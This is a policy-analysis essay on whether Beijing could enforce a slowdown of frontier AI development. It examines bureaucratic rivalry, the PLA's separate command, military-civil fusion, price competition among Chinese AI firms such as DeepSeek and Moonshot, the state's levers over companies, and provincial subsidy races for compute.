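The plans also reflect the NDRC's concern for growth. According to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Wang promised transition periods to reduce the burden on companies and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they can try out new products under lighter rules. Wang also wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and weaknesses in their systems. Disclosure could be the most useful part of the package for a later slowdown, because the central government can't restrain research it doesn't know about. Its value will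 depend on whether the final law punishes companies that fail to disclose.

Lawmakers have already found wording that can satisfy both camps. An article added to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, but it creates no detailed duties, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would have expected this sort of text from officials who needed each other's approval.

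Meanwhile, several bodies are writing AI standards. MIIT counted nearly 200 key standards by August. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the market regulator, which isn't among the five main players, told reporters in November that China had led work on 78 international standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as smart cities. TC260, a technical committee with ties to the CAC, has its own programme. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations came to the committee's AI safety meeting in May to discuss 16 proposed standards. A meeting of that size gives outsiders many chances to influence the wording.

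Having many standards doesn't make the rules strict, and many of the standards have nothing to do with dangerous models. Still, some officials and experts take the risks of frontier AI seriously. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a new standards roadmap reflects growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The British institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping users develop biological weapons. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the Chinese association mainly represented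 the country abroad and advised the government, and was not set up to do such testing itself.

The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under MIIT. Because it is a coalition, the government didn't have to choose one institution to be responsible for AI safety. Some members test models themselves, though the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear. One of the MIIT bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI. It helps coordinate the national semiconductor association and serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development and balance the members concerned about safety.

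This arrangement would leave Xi badly informed if he had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to train further. He couldn't simply trust the company, which would have a stake in the answer. The CAC has more experience checking whether chatbots give acceptable answers about Taiwan than checking whether they could escape human control. Xi could ask the association's scientists, several of whom have warned about catastrophic risks for years, but they have no power to enter a laboratory and inspect a model.

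### The army's separate chain of command

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to Xi's Central Military Commission, and even the defence ministry commands few troops.

The law follows the same division. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. In 2023, the State Council and the commission jointly issued national rules on drone flights, which affect both civilian and military airspace. An order from the CAC or MIIT to slow AI would not bind a military research institute. To cover the military, Xi would have to act as chairman of the commission or have the State Council and the commission issue the order jointly.

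The PLA itself has mixed views on AI. Its planners hope that AI will help commanders decide faster and let drones fight in large groups. But Sam Bresnick, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), found that many Chinese defence experts doubted whether such systems were reliable enough to use in war. Officers who distrust a weapon might accept limits on when it can fire, but they would have much less reason to accept limits on research, since they could expect the United States to continue its own.

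Much of the army's AI comes from civilian suppliers. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, companies and universities develop technology for the armed forces, and military technology flows back into the economy. Xi made this a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a new Party commission to direct it.

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy searched about 66,000 purchasing records for *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Military units and state defence companies had published the records in 2020. The search found 343 contracts for AI equipment, which named 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010.

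*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies from outside the traditional defence sector.

Public records probably omit the most sensitive contracts, and much of what they cover is ordinary equipment such as drones and image-recognition software. So these studies don't establish how much frontier AI the army buys or builds, but they make it hard to believe that military AI comes from a few state arsenals that the centre could easily watch.

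This dependence on civilian companies gives a regulator some indirect power over the PLA. If private developers stopped training larger models, the PLA would eventually stop getting better ones, unless it could train its own. But it could keep using any model it had already downloaded. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with ties to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military tool on Llama, a model the American company Meta had made freely available.

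The same ties would give companies a way around a civilian order. A firm with a defence contract could describe a large training run as military work, and CAC inspectors might have no right to look at it. Army buyers who wanted the model would have reason to support the claim. MIIT would be on both sides, since it promotes the civilian industry and oversees the agency that manages defence production.

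### Has national security ended the bargaining?

Some scholars think that accounts of rivalry between ministries are out of date. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that Beijing has "securitised" AI, meaning that it now treats the technology as a matter of national security. Bartley accepts that local interests and market incentives still shape policy in ordinary industries, but argues that when the Party classes a technology as strategically vital, as it has with AI and semiconductors, it takes direct control and makes companies, research institutes and local governments comply.

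Bartley attributes the change to foreign pressure. Local governments could lead AI development as long as China could buy the chips it needed abroad. American export controls cut off many of those chips, and local subsidies couldn't replace them. Beijing had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the share at about 30%. Local governments had meanwhile put their own economic gains ahead of national security. The centre therefore began to coordinate the work more tightly in 2022. In July 2025 Xi publicly attacked officials who chased ambitious projects to win promotion and avoided responsibility when the projects failed.

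More recent events support part of this argument. In 2026 a security review office blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The policy brief *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing now considers such agents strategically sensitive. Officials who can reverse a completed sale have real power over a company. The Party has also created commissions that rank above the ministries, and Xi, who chairs several of them, can end a dispute if he takes a personal interest in it.

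Bartley's evidence for coordination within Beijing is weaker. Most of it concerns the centre's struggle with local governments, so it can't show whether the CAC and the NDRC now want the same thing. He relies heavily on two official documents that promise better coordination, but such promises are common in Chinese policy, and one of the documents dates from July 2021, before the shift it is supposed to illustrate. Xi's complaint in 2025 suggests that local officials were still ignoring the centre's wishes three years after it had supposedly tightened control. Bartley partly accepts this. He concludes that the system is a hybrid of central control and bargaining, and concedes that people inside it still pursue their own interests.

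Central control over chips and AI has also served mainly to speed up their development, which nearly everyone involved wanted. The ministries gained budgets, the companies gained support and the army could expect better equipment. A slowdown would take those things away. Treating AI as a security matter could even make a slowdown harder, because it strengthens the people who see American AI as the main threat and gives them a reason to keep their own work secret.

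The 2023 episode is the better guide to what would happen to a restrictive order, but the CAC was then acting without a clear command from Xi, at a time when the leadership was turning towards growth. If Xi personally ordered a slowdown, few ministers would dare to oppose it openly. They would argue over the details, and small changes could make the order much weaker. The NDRC could ask to finish the data centres already under construction. MIIT could propose a threshold just above the models that its favoured companies were training. The army could ask for an exemption, and the civilian officials who drafted the text would have little standing to refuse.

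## How hard do Chinese AI companies compete, and what hold does the state have on them?

Even if Beijing's ministries agreed on an order to slow AI, it would work only if private companies changed what they do. Eight companies matter most in late 2026, and six of them have named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

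| Company | Main models | Who owns or funds it | Is AGI a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Founder Liang Wenfeng controls it; Tencent and the battery maker CATL are the largest outside investors | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seedance | Its founder, staff and investment firms, many of them foreign | Yes |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Public shareholders in Hong Kong; the Dutch group Prosus has the largest stake | Not a main one |
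| Moonshot | Kimi | Its founders and private investors, including Alibaba | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM | Public shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026; earlier backers include city governments | Yes |
| MiniMax | M3 | Public shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026; earlier backers include Alibaba | Yes |
| Baidu | Ernie | Public shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; founder Robin Li holds most of the votes | Not a main one |

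Liang's stated aim of building AGI seems sincere rather than marketing. He paid for DeepSeek's early research with his hedge fund's profits and took no outside money until June 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that even then he put in a controlling share of the $7 billion himself. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he had repeatedly told investors the month before the round closed that he was still pursuing AGI. Someone with that goal would probably resist a slowdown more than someone who mainly wanted to sell cloud services.

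The companies also own stakes in each other. Alibaba has backed three of the smaller developers, and Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. These investments don't seem to have weakened competition between them. In June 2026 Tencent's cloud business was selling access to DeepSeek's V4 models at discounts of up to 97.5%.

### Why does everyone keep cutting prices?

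In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price it charges businesses to use its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days (David Lin, *Forged in a Knife Fight*, 2026). Chinese commentators use the word *neijuan*, or involution, for this kind of competition, in which rivals spend more and more but none of them gains.

Prices for Chinese AI models rose for a while in early 2026, but in late May DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent. Xiaomi, a phone and car maker new to AI, then cut the prices of its MiMo models by up to 99%. In June Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba offered half off its newest Qwen model for a shopping festival, according to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026). ByteDance released a smaller version of its video generator at half the price of the standard one.

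An example shows why companies keep cutting prices. Suppose two companies share 100 customers equally, each customer costs 2 yuan to serve, and both companies charge 10 yuan. Each company makes 400 yuan. If one cuts its price to 8 yuan and wins 90 of the customers, it makes 540 yuan and its rival makes 80. The rival does better by matching the cut, and then each makes 300. Both would earn more at the old price, but either could now make 360 yuan by cutting its price to 6 and winning 90 customers again.

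The two could try to agree on a price, but Chinese competition law forbids that, and a newcomer like Xiaomi could undercut them anyway. A company that wants to develop AI more slowly faces a similar problem, because its rivals would keep going. Some managers might therefore welcome an order that bound everyone, as long as they believed the others were obeying it.

The companies do better in the real market than in this example, partly because low prices attract new customers as well as drawing existing ones from rivals. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, Chinese models handled 14.19 trillion tokens in the first week of June and American ones 3.2 trillion, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price, so the gap is probably much smaller elsewhere. Costs have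 also fallen. A technician told the newspaper that DeepSeek's V4 models need 27% of the computing power of the previous generation.

It is less clear whether the price war is ruining anyone. David Lin writes that it destroys margins across the industry, and an industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) gives figures that suggest otherwise. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek aims to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. Since the equipment lasts about five years, it would bring in about six times its cost, for a gross margin of about 83%. DeepSeek's actual margin on this business was reportedly 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026.

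That average includes months before the May price cut, so the margin may have shrunk since. The margin also leaves out salaries and the cost of developing new models. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that the bank UBS estimates gross margins of 20% to 40% for Chinese developers in general. So much of the price war seems to come from engineers making models cheaper to run, and the strongest companies can probably sustain it for years.

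### From cheap models to better ones

A price war gives companies a reason to join a race towards dangerous AI, because a company that wants to charge more has to build something its rivals can't match. The price war is not itself that race, since a company can sell an old model for next to nothing. By October discounts had mostly dried up, and analysts at Orient Securities noted that prices were falling for ordinary models while models good at complex reasoning had begun to sell at a premium, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness* reported.

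Moonshot has taken this route with Kimi K3, a very large model that is expensive to run. Zhou describes Moonshot as going for extreme performance, whereas DeepSeek settles for a reasonable profit. If Beijing stopped the price war, more companies might copy Moonshot, and frontier research could speed up.

Any lead tends to be short, because companies build on their rivals' published work. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish much of their research and release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can use the weights to run the model. Moonshot has tried to limit how much rivals benefit by restricting how large cloud companies can sell its K3 model as a service, according to Xinhua's Korean service. Published weights would also complicate a slowdown, because a company forbidden to train a new model could still improve one that a rival had already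 released.

New models come out every few months. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro in May and released V4.1 Flash in September, and Qwen3.7-Max, M3 and K3 had all come out by the end of the summer. If a team paused for half a year, most of its competitors would replace their models in that time.

Researchers also move between rival companies. David Lin points out that all of China's frontier AI companies are within a two-hour flight of each other, and that ByteDance, Tencent and others have offered millions to hire people away from rivals. In 2024 Zhou Chang, a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, left for ByteDance, and Alibaba took him to arbitration for breaking a non-compete agreement. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, later led Xiaomi's MiMo team.

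Frequent job changes in China's close-knit AI industry could both help and hurt a slowdown. Rivals would soon hear about a company secretly training a forbidden model, and would have a strong reason to report it. But if Beijing stopped only some companies, their best people could take what they knew to the others.

### What the state can do to a company

Chinese officials can pressure a private company in several ways, and they have used some of these methods far more than others on AI developers.

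A company with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party organisation, and the big internet companies have had Party committees for over a decade. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee has no such right, but officials can use it to pass on messages and hear what is going on. No Party committee is publicly known to have stopped an AI model.

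Through "golden shares", a state fund buys about 1% of a company and gets special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. The Party came up with these shares in 2013 for media companies. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since bought them in subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and could appoint one of the three directors of the ByteDance subsidiary. But these subsidiaries mostly handle news, video and other content, so a director there may have no say over what a research team trains.

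*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the state's ordinary shareholdings in 15 companies that the science ministry had named as "national champions" in AI. The average stake was 6.17%, and ten of the companies, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and Tencent, had no state shareholders.

Even a minority stake can give the state influence over a company. When the state-owned phone company China Mobile bought into iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that now also makes large AI models, iFlytek set up a strategy committee to advise on major investments and research priorities. One seat was for a director China Mobile had nominated.

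State investors have since bought a small stake in DeepSeek. They supplied about 27% of the money in its second funding round, in October 2026, up from 2% in the first, according to 凤凰网's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. All the investors in the second round together own only 17.3% of the company, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state's part of that is a little under 5% of the company.

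Liang had also made every first-round investor except the national AI fund give up its votes. The fund put 1 billion yuan into each round, and DeepSeek is now worth about 615 billion yuan, so the fund's vote can't seriously threaten his control. But as a voting shareholder, the fund may learn things that an outside regulator wouldn't.

**Licences.** Officials routinely use their licensing power over AI developers. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services, allowing companies to offer them to the public. In September 2026 it was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. But companies don't have to register models that they keep in the laboratory.

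**Credit and subsidies.** State banks and funds can favour a company or cut it off. This matters little to Tencent, which earns plenty from games, and mattered little to DeepSeek while Liang was paying. It may matter more as costs rise. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round. Cheng and Lim find that local governments mostly use money to get AI companies to follow national policy, and sometimes relax enforcement in fields they want to grow.

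That works well when the policy is to build more AI. To pay for a slowdown, officials would have to compensate a company for the profits and the lead it gave up, and nobody has tried that with a frontier developer.

**Procurement.** Government offices and state companies buy a lot of AI, and they could stop buying from a company that disobeyed. The threat is serious for a firm that sells mainly to the state, such as a maker of surveillance software, but much weaker for ByteDance, which has hundreds of millions of ordinary users. Some scholars argue that government contracts also give companies valuable training data, but Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how companies can use this data, so many rely on public, synthetic or in-house data instead. As with Party committees, there is no well-documented case of officials using procurement to make a leading developer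 slow its research.

**Action against founders.** Officials can summon a founder, keep him in the country or detain him. They can also shut down his products. In April 2018 regulators closed one of ByteDance's most popular apps, a platform for jokes, because they considered it vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology within a day, and the company promised to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

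The clearest recent case of the state's hold is Manus, a maker of AI agents whose sale Beijing reversed. Its founders moved the company from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to Meta that December for more than $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the planning commission summoned two of them, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely bars people it may investigate from leaving. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus had split from Meta and was preparing to operate independently again.

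Travel restrictions now cover many more people. Since early 2026 officials have limited foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they told some executives that their spouses and children would also need permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes new rules, in effect since 15 September, that allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial security.

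These restrictions would help Beijing enforce a slowdown, because an engineer who can't leave China is easier to punish. For now, though, their purpose is to support Chinese AI development. Officials introduced them to stop foreign companies from hiring the country's best researchers.

### Could Beijing compel any company it chose?

Many observers think the state has a strong hold on Chinese companies. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to support the state's intelligence work, and courts don't protect a company that the Party leadership has decided to punish. In a 2015 article, the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that who owns a Chinese company reveals little about how independent it is, because the state has many other ways to influence it. They found only five people with no formal ties to the Party or the state among the founders or controllers of China's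 100 largest private companies.

Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have both held seats in national political bodies. Such a seat gives a founder something to lose, but it also gives him a chance to argue for his company's interests, and Baidu has shown it is willing to lobby.

David Lin argues that China's AI boom owes as much to market forces as to the state, and that Beijing struggles to coordinate 5,100 AI firms and the provinces that back rival champions. His evidence about the origins of the boom is persuasive. No ministry planned ByteDance's 99% price cut, and DeepSeek became famous without being an official national champion. Lin doesn't dispute that Beijing has the legal power to compel its companies.

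He has less evidence that Beijing is weak. The price war would show that Beijing can't control AI companies if they had kept cutting prices after it ordered them to stop. Beijing has campaigned against involution in other industries, but it has not publicly ordered AI developers to stop cutting prices. The Party-owned Global Times presented the June cuts as a sign of technical progress. Beijing wants businesses across the economy to use AI, so it may be happy with cheap tokens.

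Cheng and Lim take a middle position. In their account the state depends on private companies for innovation, the companies depend on the state for money and favourable rules, and officials mostly steer without giving orders. But the list of national champions they studied dates from 2017 to 2019, when facial recognition was the industry's great success. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax aren't on it. Company documents also can't show whether a senior official made a phone call, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that they can't capture every channel of influence.

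They argue that companies often adjust to what they think the leadership wants without being told, which suggests that a slowdown might be easier than Lin's account implies. If Xi made it clear he considered a certain kind of research reckless, some developers might drop it before any ministry had drafted a rule. They would have to be sure he meant it, though, and for years the clearest message they have heard is that China must catch up.

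These cases of compulsion, along with Beijing's 2020 decision to halt the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group, which Chinese founders still remember, make it hard to believe that any AI company could openly defy Xi and survive. But in the Manus and ByteDance cases, officials could easily check whether they had been obeyed. They could see whether an app was available, and Meta couldn't secretly go on owning Manus. Manus also builds its agents largely on other companies' models, so its case is weak evidence about whether officials could supervise the training of a frontier model.

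Beijing also has more to lose than it used to from using these powers on the leading developers. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, which is also state-backed, each supplied about 7.7% of DeepSeek's second funding round, and their managers have to answer for that money. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to stop training larger models, some of the people lobbying against the order would be managers of state companies, who could get a meeting with a minister more easily than Liang could.

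## Why do provinces compete over AI when Beijing asks them not to?

AI companies would also have allies outside the capital. Provinces and cities have spent heavily on attracting AI developers and building data centres, and since July 2025 national leaders have repeatedly told them in public to stop copying each other. The leaders wanted provinces to waste less money on AI, not to do less of it. That is a much milder request than an order to slow down, and many provinces seem to have carried on regardless.

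### Careers as a contest

The usual explanation is the promotion tournament, a theory that the economist Zhou Li'an and others developed in the early 2000s. In China, the Party leadership appoints the heads of provinces, provinces appoint the heads of cities, and cities appoint the heads of counties. According to the theory, superiors compare officials of equal rank on results that are easy to see, above all economic growth, and promote those who do best.

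Suppose ten mayors want the same job in the provincial government, and each can build a data centre for 500 million yuan. Each has a one-in-ten chance of the job whether all of them build or none do, and if none do, their cities save 5 billion yuan. But a mayor who holds back alone falls behind the other nine, and he doesn't get to keep the money he saves. If he builds, he will probably have left office before the debts come due.

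*Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* (2015) lists the conditions Zhou thought a tournament needs. Superiors must control appointments, and contestants must not be able to collude easily. Results must be measurable, comparable between places and within each official's power to affect. Data centres and AI companies meet these last three conditions well, but caution is hard to measure or compare because nobody can count the models that a city's companies decided not to train.

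The best-known support for the theory is Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They found that China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts if they had better economic results.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) came to the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They built a database of Central Committee members and estimated how each ranked within the Party. They did not find that strong growth had earned anyone a higher rank at any Party congress since the reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did help.

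The two studies measured different things, since a governor can win a promotion without rising far among Central Committee members. But most later work on provincial leaders supports the findings of Shih and colleagues. Tao Ran and colleagues retested the theory in 2010 with data for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002 and found no tournament, as *Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* reports. Records of provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 similarly show that work ties with central leaders improved their chances of promotion and that economic performance didn't. For city leaders, the evidence for a tournament tends to disappear when researchers make reasonable changes to their methods, while the evidence for counties is somewhat more robust.

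Superiors may also be trying to reward results and failing. *The Limits of Meritocracy* compared two measures of how well Chinese mayors enforced the one-child policy. The mayors' own reports predicted who won promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. These findings best fit a government that wanted to promote capable people but underestimated how hard it was to verify their results. A mayor who falsely reported that no company in his city was training a forbidden model might therefore be as likely to win promotion as one who had stopped the training.

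If growth doesn't get provincial leaders promoted, they must have other reasons to compete over AI. Some may believe that growth helps them anyway. Revenue is another reason, because successful AI companies pay taxes, and Shih and colleagues found that collecting revenue did help a career. And if rank depends on ties to the top, provincial leaders have to watch what the top leader wants. This supports the single-ruler argument more than the tournament theory would, because a personal order from Xi could then outweigh a good growth figure, though he would first have to convince provincial leaders, like the companies, that he meant it.

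### What a city can offer an AI company

The central government started this competition itself. Its 2017 AI plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 but did not detail how to reach it. MacroPolo, a former research group on the Chinese economy, read the goal as a signal to local officials that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 policies to support AI, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

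The provinces had their own reasons for taking up the national AI plan. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) compares that plan with the ones provinces wrote in response. The national plan mentions international competition and related terms 14 times, compared with 11 times in all the provincial plans combined. It mentions national security eight times, compared with four. Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, gave competition between Chinese regions as a main reason for its plan, noting that other provinces had already published theirs.

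Counting words is a crude method, and a provincial plan has no need to repeat the centre's views on geopolitics, so the targets are better evidence. Beijing wanted China's core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan of output in 2020. The local targets added up to about 432 billion, although only around half the provinces had set any. (Some targets were for a later year, so Khanal and colleagues estimated the equivalent for 2020.) Sichuan has since promised more than ten nationally influential large language models by 2027, Global Times reported. Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024) sets a target of raising the province's computing power by half between 2025 and 2027.

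To meet such targets, local governments pay part of the companies' costs. Their most distinctive tool is the compute voucher, which a company uses to pay part of its bill for renting time in a data centre. Gregory and Hammond (2026), in American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, put the usual share at 30% to 60%. They give these terms for the four cities where all eight of China's most important AI companies have their headquarters:

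| City | Share of compute costs covered | Leading AI companies based there |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made compute, 30% for foreign | ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, Baidu |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees | MiniMax |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups | Tencent |

A typical voucher is worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Gregory and Hammond put the city's whole programme at 10 billion yuan over four years, and it is also setting up a $13 billion state fund for AI. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. In a slowdown, the payment for open-sourcing models would add to the problem of published weights.

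Many places also issue model vouchers, which help ordinary businesses buy AI services. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) compares these measures to how China built its steel, solar, battery and electric-car industries. The central government named a priority, provinces competed to subsidise it, and many ended up with a "local champion", a company they supported against other provinces' companies. Z.ai, which received early money from city governments, fits this pattern.

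Vouchers don't pay for much frontier research, however. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they can help a start-up train a small specialised model but don't cover the cost of training a big general-purpose one. So if every province cancelled its vouchers, DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably carry on much as before.

### From Xi's question to Xinhua's complaint

In July 2025, at a meeting in Beijing on urban development, Xi complained that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). People's Daily put the remark on its front page, so provincial leaders would have known about it.

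In August, Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning commission, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI and said that provinces should each build on their own strengths, Fortune reported. In November, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, told provincial governments to stop duplicating high-tech projects, according to *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership* (Li, 2025).

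Six months later, in May 2026, the state news agency Xinhua was still complaining about local governments competing to attract investment in computing power, which it warned was a "vicious cycle". *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment-promotion site, repeated the warning and reported that data centres were using less than 30% of their capacity while their running costs kept rising.

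Some of its examples look much like the contest between the ten mayors. A manufacturing city near Shanghai had little AI industry and little need for computing power, but introduced vouchers because its neighbours had them. Companies redeemed few of the city's vouchers. Other cities attracted firms that set up a local shell company to collect the subsidy but kept their staff and technology elsewhere.

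Local officials also found ways around the national rules on who may build a computing centre and where. Some got a private company to build the centre and lease out its capacity, on condition that it also brought other businesses to the city. Others had a state-owned company buy the servers without formally building a centre. The head of one such company in eastern China said this "allows us to circumvent regulatory guidance". His company carries much of the risk, because the subsidies go to the AI firms that use the servers, and because a new generation of chips comes out about every two years while the accounts are based on the old ones lasting four or five.

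### Did anyone change course?

Some provinces have complied. Beijing now says that data centres should use at least 60% of their capacity, and it has ruled out new large ones in cities where existing ones use less than 50%. Several expansions have stopped, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, May 2026).

Subsidies continued elsewhere. In early June, about three weeks after Xinhua's warning, an official statistics newspaper reported that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, was setting aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, along with a 3 billion yuan fund for AI and related industries (Lian, 2026). The same newspaper reported that Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing and the electricity for it, and had already disbursed more than half of its 2 billion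 yuan industrial fund (Zhang and Xu, 2026). In August it reported that Xinjiang, in the far north-west, wanted to go from being a major energy province to being a major computing one (Remina, 2026).

These are favourable articles about places proud of their spending, and some of the programmes may predate the warnings. Only a count of new projects before and after July 2025 could show whether the total fell. The articles are better evidence of what local officials thought they could say in public. A year after Xi's question, they didn't seem to think advertising an AI subsidy would get them into trouble.

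They had good reason to think so, because Beijing kept rewarding what it criticised:

- The planning commission had itself encouraged local governments to issue compute vouchers, in guidance that followed a meeting in December 2023.
- Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's success, China's leaders encouraged local governments to put AI into use faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment.
- Zhang Kailin gave his August warning while presenting a national plan to speed up AI.
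- Provinces that want money from the 60 billion yuan national AI fund usually have to put in some of their own, as Gregory and Hammond note.
- In November 2025, the month of He Lifeng's warning, data centres that used Chinese chips began to get subsidies of up to half their electricity costs.
- A national programme from January 2026 requires every province to promote AI in manufacturing.

Xinhua similarly published an admiring report within about a week of its complaint, *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026), from the city of Hami in Xinjiang.

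Xi's own words were also open to interpretation. He asked whether every province should develop these industries but didn't name any that should stop, so a governor could fully agree with him and assume he meant other provinces.

The episode is weak evidence that provinces would defy a clear order to slow AI, because Beijing sent them two messages and they followed the one that came with money. The workarounds are stronger evidence, because the national rules were clear enough that local officials went to some trouble to avoid them, even though they stood to gain only a half-empty data centre.

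Even full obedience wouldn't have slowed AI. The investment-promotion article recommends judging local officials more by how much of their computing power is in use and less by how much they have built. That might well reduce waste, but officials would then compete for customers to use the chips, and few customers can use as many as a company training a large model.

### East and west

Not every province copies its neighbours. In 2022 the planning commission launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to send computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap power and cool weather. It has eight national hubs with ten data-centre clusters. Work that needs an instant answer, such as running a chatbot, was to stay in the east, while less urgent work, such as training models, could move west. Solar power from some western projects costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour,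 compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

Gregory and Hammond regard Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, as a success for this division of labour. It has no leading AI developer and hasn't tried to create one. It has more than 50 data centres, and the companies involved include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Gregory and Hammond estimate that the centres' combined AI capacity is roughly equal to 47,000 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, or about a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

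The Strategist is much more critical, and reports that Guizhou has yet to make a profit from its data centres and has heavy debts and corruption in its data industry. Some western centres use only 20% to 30% of their capacity because they lack fast connections, skilled workers and local customers. The plan also created new competition. Shaanxi wasn't chosen as a hub, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

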